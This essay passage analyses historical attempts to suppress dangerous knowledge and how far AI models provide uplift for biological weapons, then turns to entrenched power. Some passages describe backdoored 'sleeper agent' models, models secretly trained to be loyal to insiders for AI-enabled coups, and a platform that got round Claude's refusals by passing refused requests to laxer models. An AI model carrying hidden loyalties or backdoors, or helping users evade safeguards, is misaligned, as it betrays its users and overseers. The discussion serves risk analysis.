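Warren based his decision largely on the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would damage press freedom, but people can overthrow dictators, repeal bad laws and correct judges' mistakes. If he wrongly ruled against the government, the result could be nuclear annihilation, which nobody could correct. This is an unusually clear judicial statement of the case for acting before an irreversible harm occurs, but Warren compared the two worst outcomes without estimating how likely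 either was. That comparison would justify suppressing almost any publication with a remote connection to nuclear war. His own finding about industry and scientists suggested that the worst outcome was unlikely to follow from one article.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the concepts in the article could be worked out from public sources. The physicist Hans Bethe told the court that public sources did not reveal them. Scientists quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* thought that many competent colleagues could work them out from public documents. Morland's success supports the quoted scientists, although his interviews also helped him. In support of Bethe's view, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had for years challenged his graduate students to design a hydrogen bomb, and none had managed it.

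The restraint lasted just over six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report with details of weapon design on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Officials said they had declassified it by mistake. Warren heard the magazine's argument in a closed session on 12 June and refused three days later to lift the injunction.

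Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote to a senator explaining how much he had deduced from public sources. He sent copies of the letter to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. Once the information was public, the government dropped its case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

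The injunction did not bind Hansen because it did not name him. The government had more success in 1950, when it persuaded *Scientific American* to alter an article by Bethe about the hydrogen bomb and burn the 3,000 copies already printed. The recall was possible because the magazine could still get those copies back.

### The H5N1 papers

The Federation of American Scientists had warned Warren that another technology, such as genetic engineering, might raise the same conflict. Genetic engineering did so in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Fouchier's team submitted its results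 to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

Late that year the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit details that would let others repeat the work. Although the board could not compel them to comply, the journals waited. They asked for a system that would give the missing details to researchers with a legitimate need for them, but officials never found a workable one.

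In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. It had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early accounts suggested, and that the details might help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Kawaoka's paper came out in May.

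The Dutch government had stronger powers than the American board, because it required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad. It granted the licence in April, and *Science* published the paper in June. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, so it remained unclear whether a government could use export law in this way.

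The request to omit details lasted about four months. The US government then turned to earlier stages of research and began to review the risks of projects before funding them. From 2014 to 2017, it also paused new funding for some work that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. Laboratories that hold dangerous strains of bird flu must also register and have their staff vetted. These rules can prevent researchers from producing a dangerous result, so nobody has to decide whether to suppress it.

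### Strong cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. At the start of the 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Intelligence agencies and police feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their communications.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991 and let people copy it for free. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. The export rules didn't apply to printed books, although anyone abroad could scan the pages and run the program.

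Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission before he published his encryption program. It told him that he needed a licence to put the program online, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because it set no firm deadlines for officials and did not provide prompt court review. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government removed most of the controls in January 2000, so Bernstein won in practice without setting a lasting appeals court precedent.

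The controls failed against PGP almost immediately, but they influenced commercial products for years. Netscape, for example, sold a web browser abroad with much weaker encryption than its American version. In 1995 a French researcher broke the weaker encryption on one message in about eight days, using idle computers. Companies obeyed the rules because they had offices, customers and profits to lose, while someone who just wanted strong encryption could download PGP.

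### Files for printed guns

The State Department used the same export law against Defense Distributed, a Texas group that published files for a 3D-printed pistol in May 2013. According to Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*, the pistol fired a single shot and was not a good gun by any measure. Within days, the department ordered the group to take the files down, and it complied. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

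Defense Distributed sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let it resume publishing while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were free speech, despite the headline in Popular Science. Like Warren, the judges compared the two possible mistakes. If they wrongly made the group wait, it could publish later, but if they wrongly let it publish, the files would stay online indefinitely. That reasoning is sound for new designs, but it came too late for the 2013 pistol, whose files were already public.

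The federal government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states persuaded another court to block the agreement. Federal export rules still restrict posting ready-to-print gun files online. New Jersey sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter in 2018. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes how the state also made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. Courthouse News reports that the state's acting attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, says that without the restrictions, felons and domestic abusers could get untraceable guns with no background check.

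A unanimous appeals court upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge to New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Krause (2026), *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*). It rejected the argument that all computer code is protected speech and set out a five-factor test for deciding which code is. The court declined in April to rehear the case (Knapp (2026), *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers any code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expression.

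New Jersey can prosecute a publisher it can find, and it may discourage casual sharing, but it has little power over foreign websites. The added risk from the files depends on how easily someone can otherwise get a gun. An American who can buy a gun legally gains little from a printed one, while a buyer who would fail a background check gains more. The files could add even more risk in Japan, where few civilians can own guns, although ammunition is also hard to get there.

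### Publication, withdrawal and materials

| | Hydrogen bomb article | H5N1 papers | Strong cryptography | Printed gun files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Injunction under the Atomic Energy Act | Advice in the US; export licence in the Netherlands | Export licences and a criminal investigation | Export rules, then state criminal law |
| Restraint before publication | Just over six months | About four months in the US | Years for Bernstein; none for PGP | Years for Defense Distributed's later files |
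| Withdrawal afterwards | Not attempted for the article | Not attempted | Not feasible for PGP | Failed; copies stayed online |
| Control of materials | Strong: nuclear fuel and specialised factories | Fairly strong: virus samples and secure laboratories | None: any computer would do | Weak for printers; varies by country for ammunition |
| What ended the attempt | A newspaper printed similar information | The board changed its advice | The government relaxed the rules | New Jersey's law has survived in the courts so far |

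Restraint before publication lasted only while the people who had the information obeyed and nobody else released it. *The Progressive*, Bernstein and the two flu teams all asked officials or submitted their work for review before publishing. Zimmermann did neither. In the pistol case, the State Department learned about the design only after it was online.

Controls on materials have lasted much longer. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie calls control over nuclear fuel the most prominent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Such controls do not depend on secrecy, so they can still work after the knowledge is published. They are least useful for software, because the material needed is an ordinary computer.

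### Tacit knowledge and the loss of weapons skills

A person with both the text and the materials may still fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully put into writing. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compare it with riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches children with a long list of instructions.

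MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit skill, so people could partly lose the ability to do it. Textbooks would preserve the physics, but the designers' judgement would be lost if they retired without training successors. After a gap of perhaps two generations, by MacKenzie's estimate, anyone who wanted the bomb would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

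Mackenzie and Spinardi take part of their evidence from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Some physicists expected the design to be easy once they had the nuclear fuel, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Mackenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer simulations, some with up to a million lines of code, did not replace human judgement.

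In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the American atomic bomb, with measurements and a detailed description. Soviet scientists still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. By itself, the delay is weak evidence that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union was also recovering from a war and had to produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions.

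A failure inside the United States shows the role of skill, as distinct from materials, more clearly. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes how the government opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device. Livermore was trying new designs, however, so its failures do not show how hard it would have been to copy an old one.

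The United States has since lost some of these skills by accident. In the 2000s it needed more of a warhead material it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had left. Relearning the process cost tens of millions of dollars more than planned and delayed work on the warheads by at least a year. This supports the claim that people can lose weapons skills, but also shows that a rich country can recover them fairly quickly when it still has the factories and a few records.

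There is also evidence that people without experience can make considerable progress. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American experiment in the 1960s, in which Livermore asked a few young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but only on paper, so they did not need the skills of the machinists, chemists and engineers who would have had to build it.

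Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. They also accept that some of the skills survive in civilian nuclear power and other industries, and that a newcomer benefits from knowing how hard earlier countries found the task. Dennis concludes more modestly that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail in its early stages, but probably does not stop it. The evidence supports Dennis's conclusion better than the idea that countries could uninvent the bomb. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of a larger disarmament process that also includes dismantling materials and institutions.

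The four precedents fit the modest version too. Morland's article has been public since 1979, and only India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb for the first time. Nobody has shown that either needed the article. The full H5N1 papers have been available since 2012, and there has been no known attack based on them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because very few people try to start a pandemic and failed attempts might never be discovered.

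Skill matters for printed guns as well. In 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade guns, some with printed parts. He killed two people nearby, but his guns jammed repeatedly, and many more people might have died otherwise.

Even encryption once required some skill. When researchers in 1999 gave twelve people ninety minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP, only a third managed it. Messaging apps now encrypt automatically, so most users have never had to think about keys. Dennis describes the same change in biology. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories with an unusually skilled technician, but companies later built machines that anyone with ordinary training can use to run it. Tacit knowledge can therefore become less of a barrier even if nobody publishes a new secret.

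A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose a million people read a dangerous text, one in 10,000 of them has the skill to use it, one in 100 can get the materials, and one in 1,000 wants to cause a disaster. If these traits are independent, the expected number of people with all three is 0.001. If a new product does most of the skilled work, so that one reader in ten can manage the rest, the expected number rises a thousandfold to 1, even though the text is unchanged and still can't be recalled. The traits are not independent in practice, since someone who badly wants a weapon may learn the skill or pay for it, and a government can hire a team. Experiments on whether AI helps novices are meant to measure changes in the share of people with enough skill.

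### The case against suppression

Supporters of free speech object that officials rarely confine secrecy to the dangerous details. Warren saw no reason why the public needed the technical details of a hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy, and he was probably right. But while Morland was researching his article, he persuaded a congressman to send the Department of Energy some questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions. During the lawsuit, the department also classified a letter in which government scientists complained to a senator about how officials were handling the case, which shows that a power to suppress bomb designs can also protect officials from criticism.

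The scientists complained that the government had revealed more than the magazine had. Its sworn statements tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct, which nobody could have learned from public sources. Before the lawsuit, a foreign weapons designer would have had only an amateur's theory in a small magazine. Hansen even ran a competition to design a hydrogen bomb, to be won by the first person whose entry the department classified. A government can avoid this publicity by acting quietly, as the US government did with *Scientific American*, but then outsiders can hardly check whether the suppression is justified.

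Secrecy also slows useful research. Other flu laboratories needed the H5N1 teams' methods to test their results, and sharing the methods privately would have required officials to decide which scientists around the world should have access. Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapons designer who became the magazine's most useful expert witness, had campaigned for years to declassify one of the concepts in Morland's article because researchers needed it for civilian work on fusion energy.

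Cryptography is the best example of a government misjudging the harm. Strong encryption now protects bank transfers, medical records and online purchases. The export controls did lasting damage, because programmers built the weak versions allowed for export into software that people kept using. In 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption and that attackers could trick visitors' browsers into using it.

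The agencies were partly right, since criminals do use encryption and police still complain that it blocks investigations. But the agencies underestimated how much everyone else would need it. A precaution against a technology that can't be recalled can therefore cause harm that is slow to undo, and Warren did not allow for this when he compared the two possible mistakes.

Fears about bombs and viruses are not necessarily as exaggerated as fears about encryption were. Encryption is mainly defensive, and it protects a bank even if every thief has it too. Publishing a recipe for a weapon does not protect anyone in the same way, although some of the research behind it may help defenders. A government deciding whether to suppress something therefore needs to estimate how many people would use it for protection, as well as how many would misuse it.

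In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that the public could reasonably debate encryption policy without the classified information. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had obtained security clearances and received classified briefings. Officials often say that outsiders would share their fears if they could see the secret evidence, and the committee's work tested that claim.

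## Whether AI models make dangerous knowledge usable

In the earlier example of a million people who read a dangerous text, a product that did most of the skilled work raised the expected number of capable attackers a thousandfold. An AI model could be such a product. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with a model than without one, and most attempts to measure it concern biology.

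### Public facts, tailored help and new designs

A model that repeats public facts may save an attacker some searching, but it doesn't add to the information that can't be withdrawn, because those facts would remain in libraries and online if every model disappeared.

A model can also select the facts a particular user needs and help when something goes wrong. A student whose cell cultures keep dying can tell a chatbot what she did and ask what to change. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes this kind of troubleshooting as an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. The provider of a closed model can stop offering such help, but it cannot take back what users have learned. If the weights are public, anyone who keeps a copy can continue to get help.

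A model may even produce new designs. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that AI had composed complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. These viruses are harmless to people, but if someone published a workable design for a harmful one, nobody could recall it, even if the developer shut the model down the same day. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, adds that combining general models with specialised biological tools may create abilities that tests of either alone would miss.

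A rule that stopped models from repeating textbook facts would therefore achieve little. The case for rules in advance depends on whether tailored help and new designs from models let people do things they could not do before.

### The randomised laboratory trial

On written tests, models do better than most specialists. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But people who use a model may not get the full benefit of its knowledge. Hindustan Times reports that experts averaged 22 percent on one such test, novices with AI help scored 28 percent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own. Some of the gap between the novices and the models may be because the novices used older models, but the novices probably also ignored or misunderstood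 good answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

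The primary endpoint, the result the researchers had committed in advance to treat as the main one, was completing all three core tasks.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

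The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. But the trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

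Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval is again wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success. This analysis is weaker evidence than the primary endpoint because they chose it after the trial. Still, people with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps, so a modest benefit is likely.

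If the share of readers with enough skill rose 2.6 times, the upper end of the interval, the expected number of capable attackers in the earlier example would go from 0.001 to 0.0026, far less than the thousandfold rise. The comparison is rough because succeeding at one supervised task is much easier than completing a whole project.

Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers. Novices are unlikely to spot these errors. People who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. These results fit the argument that people learn practical skills by watching and doing. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Tacit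 knowledge may be less of a barrier to some laboratory work than experts think, with or without AI.

### What the trial leaves open about newer models

The researchers used models without safety classifiers, so classifiers can't explain the small effect. They also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real project. But the trial could understate the danger today, because the models date from mid-2025, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and none had software that could automate laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

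Such research lags behind new models. The last session was in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and Anthropic announced a considerably more capable model that June. A regulator who waits for a laboratory trial of each model will usually be reading results for an older one. If the developer has published the new model's weights by then, a bad result will come too late to recall them.

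No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, but they had only eight and ten participants, too few to support firm conclusions. It also lists a study in which models made novices about four times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer, a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory.

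Reflection, the developer of the Beam model, ran a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample was small, one result was a large outlier and the findings were not statistically significant. These flaws weaken a reassuring conclusion as much as they would an alarming one. Comparing two models also can't by itself show that neither helps, because both might help equally. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

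A large uplift for novices might not raise the risk in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They were judging a hypothetical result, but it makes sense for risk to rise less than uplift if attackers also need materials and a motive.

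The same improvement can matter much more to people who are already competent. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A novice with a 20 percent chance at each step will complete it about once in ten million tries. If a model raises the chance at each step to 30 percent, the novice becomes almost sixty times more likely to succeed, but the chance of success is still only about six in a million. A trained team with an 80 percent chance at each step succeeds 11 percent of the time. If a model raises the chance at each step to 90 percent, the team succeeds 35 percent of the time. The team's gain is only about threefold, but it is more worrying because it adds far more to the chance of success. Real teams can repeat failed steps, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a trial of novices cannot settle how dangerous a model is because it does not measure how much the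 model helps trained teams.

### Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5

Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about trained people in its *System Card* (June 2026), which covers both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

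Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The strongest evidence for a higher rating came from a harmless exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team that had one. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

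Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model can make up for missing expertise, at least on some tasks. That may be right, but there were only six teams and all of them used Mythos 5, so nobody can tell how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The graders also estimated the time saved rather than measuring it.

Anthropic did not place the model at CB-2 because of results from other tests. In an exercise on catastrophic biological scenarios, five teams produced plans with the model's help, and every plan had at least one critical gap. The model rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new, and it often went along with a flawed plan after detecting the flaw. It was therefore much better at giving tailored help than at producing new designs. Anthropic did not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory.

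Both the CB-2 judgement and the statement about well-resourced actors come from Anthropic alone. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte probed the model, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded one of the design tests, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and interpreted the results. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the company also claims models of this class can give guidance beyond what people usually find online. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the dangerous answers. Anthropic could benefit from making its model sound powerful, but also from avoiding a rating that might require costlier safeguards, so its interests don't clearly favour overstating or understating the danger.

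In September Anthropic reached the same two verdicts on the successor, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about the higher threshold.

These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues studied novices handling equipment with 2025 models, whereas Anthropic mostly studied trained people making plans with a 2026 model. Anthropic's chemical testers also found that the model could do more for users with more expertise. Practical skill still limits what most people can do with published knowledge, but the evidence for this limit is much weaker for people who are already skilled.

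### Controls on users and data

A company with a closed model can decide who gets its help with biology. Anthropic blocks advanced biology requests to Fable 5 and, in its own apps, passes them to a weaker model. It is also setting up a programme to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's capabilities. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wants such capabilities limited to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). He argues that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons.

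Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to control who uses a model. In September it disclosed that it had banned working scientists in five cases where their use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. The company could not say that the scientists intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes one case in which a grant application called the researchers civilians although the work was linked to a military institute. They reached Claude through another company's platform, which passed any request that Claude refused to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator came back under new identities.

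In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked the researcher's access to its more capable models, but not to weaker ones. Vetting doesn't protect against theft either, and Anthropic concedes that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights.

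Developers can instead withhold hazardous data from training, as they can with language models before publishing the weights. This matters even more for specialised biological models, which process sequences without information about the user's intent and so cannot refuse a dangerous request. The training data for ESM3, a protein model, left out sequences that raised safety concerns. Yet *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes tests in which ESM3 reconstructed known hazardous proteins in a large share of attempts. Apparently, a model that has learned the patterns common to many proteins can reconstruct some that it was not trained on.

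The tests show that removing data from training does not guarantee that the model loses the ability. They do not show that ESM3 would help an attacker much, because the testers gave it part of each protein's sequence and structure, and anyone who has those may be able to look up the rest.

Developers also have to decide what counts as hazardous, since vaccine work needs much of the same biology. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes removing only a very small set of the most dangerous topics from general models. A wider set of risky but useful research would go into separate models for legitimate scientists.

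*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes controlling pathogen data, with five levels of protection depending on how much each type could add to a model's dangerous abilities. More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls for this purpose. Such controls can do little about sequences that have been in public databases for years, but they are more promising for new results, because the laboratory that produces them still holds every copy. The laboratory would then need a way to share the results with scientists who have a good reason to see them. Journals asked for such a system during the H5N1 dispute, but officials never managed to provide one.

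## Entrenched power

Controls on who may use a dangerous model depend on someone being able to stop the people who run them if those people abuse their authority. Usually someone can, because courts overrule officials, voters remove governments and journalists expose companies. Power is entrenched when these checks no longer work, because whoever holds it has disabled them or no longer needs the people who operate them.

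Suppose a president jails a journalist on a false charge. An independent court can free her and award damages, and voters can remove the president at the next election. If the president has already filled the court with loyalists and cancelled the election, nobody can correct this injustice or any that follow. Entrenchment damages the means of correction, so a harm that would otherwise be reversible lasts as long as the ruler wants.

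Power is entrenched when its holder can keep others from checking it or taking it away, which requires more than a high market share or a large election victory. Google handled about 90 percent of American internet searches, but the government could still sue it and win. In August 2024 a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google would be entrenched if it could prevent such a ruling or safely ignore one. Similarly, a party that wins two thirds of the seats can repeal its opponents' laws, but the opponents can restore them if they win next time. The party starts to entrench itself when it uses its majority to make sure that it can't lose.

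### Replacing people who can refuse

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators got inside and voted within three hours to end it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April and attributed the failure of martial law partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that every government depends on people in this way. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. If it antagonises them too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

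Autonomous weapons and AI officials could remove this limit. A president who wants 1,000 soldiers to storm a parliament needs most of them to comply. If 1,000 drones run the same model, whoever decides how the model responds to illegal orders in effect decides for all of them. Drones could also make abuse harder, since ones that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than frightened conscripts.

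*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three main dangers. One is that leaders will replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. A small group could then seize power even in an established democracy, because it would no longer need many people to cooperate.

### Hidden loyalty and exclusive access

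The loyalty could also be secret. An executive or a few engineers at an AI company might train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its customers. If the army and the civil service later adopted the model, those insiders would have AI systems loyal to them in both. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on.

Part of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, so a developer can't assume it will fix a model that somebody has tampered with. But a date trigger is much simpler than loyalty to a person, which would require the model to recognise chances to help that person in situations its trainers never anticipated.

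The other danger is exclusive access to the best systems. Suppose the head of a company or an intelligence agency controls the only model that can break into military networks, and nobody else will have a comparable one for six months. Rivals might not know what it can do, let alone have time to prepare. Anthropic had a reasonable safety purpose for giving Mythos 5 to only a small group of partners, but the decision shows that unequal access to a leading model is already normal.

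Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. The evidence for hidden loyalty and exclusive access comes from laboratory results, ordinary business practice and scenarios based on them.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a different route to entrenchment that doesn't require anyone to plot. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments do the same to keep up with other countries. Each decision may be sensible, and every AI system may do what its owner asks. Together, though, these decisions mean that companies and governments no longer need people very much, so they have less reason to serve them.

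Citizens could lose leverage over their government if it came to rely on AI companies for most of its tax revenue. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's work and spending. A strike that halts half of that activity costs it 40 percent of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. If AI companies later supply 80 percent of the revenue and people 20 percent, the same strike costs it 10 percent. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

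They also think that trying to fix one problem can worsen another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would protect people from poverty. But people who once funded the government would then depend on it, and officials could threaten to stop the payments. People might also be richer and safer than before, so there might never be an obvious moment to object.

The argument depends on the claim that governments serve people largely because they need people's labour and taxes. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since most no longer work but governments still protect their pensions because they vote. Norway has also stayed democratic despite its oil, although it was a democracy long before it found any. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that working people still staff the institutions that protect pensioners' votes. Both examples suggest that well-established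 institutions can keep working for decades after governments come to depend less on their people, which would give people more time to respond.

| | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains control | A leader or small group | Possibly no person at all |
| Is it deliberate? | Yes | It need not be |
| Speed | Could be sudden | Incremental |
| Best time to act | Before the group moves | While people still have bargaining power |
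| Proposed remedies | Ban AI help with coups, audit models for hidden loyalties, share access | Measure human influence, require human oversight, tax AI revenue, strengthen democratic institutions |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a similar contrast. It classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, and concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, as society integrates AI. A pre-release test could detect a model's hidden loyalty, but it could hardly show that a million separate purchases of a harmless model will leave voters with less influence.

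*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out mechanisms and assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is fair because people who lose their jobs and influence may strike, vote or sabotage data centres, any of which could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might fail because AI companies could spend their growing wealth on politics and public opinion, but they don't estimate how likely it is to fail. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing people from losing power, and expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

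Each of the two dangers can make the other worse. A government that controls everyone's income is a more attractive target for a coup, and one that no longer needs human soldiers is easier for a small group to seize.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

There is better evidence on surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local security agencies in China bought facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether it worked. It uses news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government contracts, about 28,000 of which were between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

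They compared each prefecture, an area below the level of a province, with itself over time, and allowed for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by 18 events (one standard deviation), the number of security AI contracts rose by roughly 0.7 (about 0.20 standard deviations) in the next quarter. The effect is modest unless unrest is severe. An average prefecture had only 2.4 events and 1.7 contracts a quarter, so doubling its unrest would predict less than a tenth of an extra contract.

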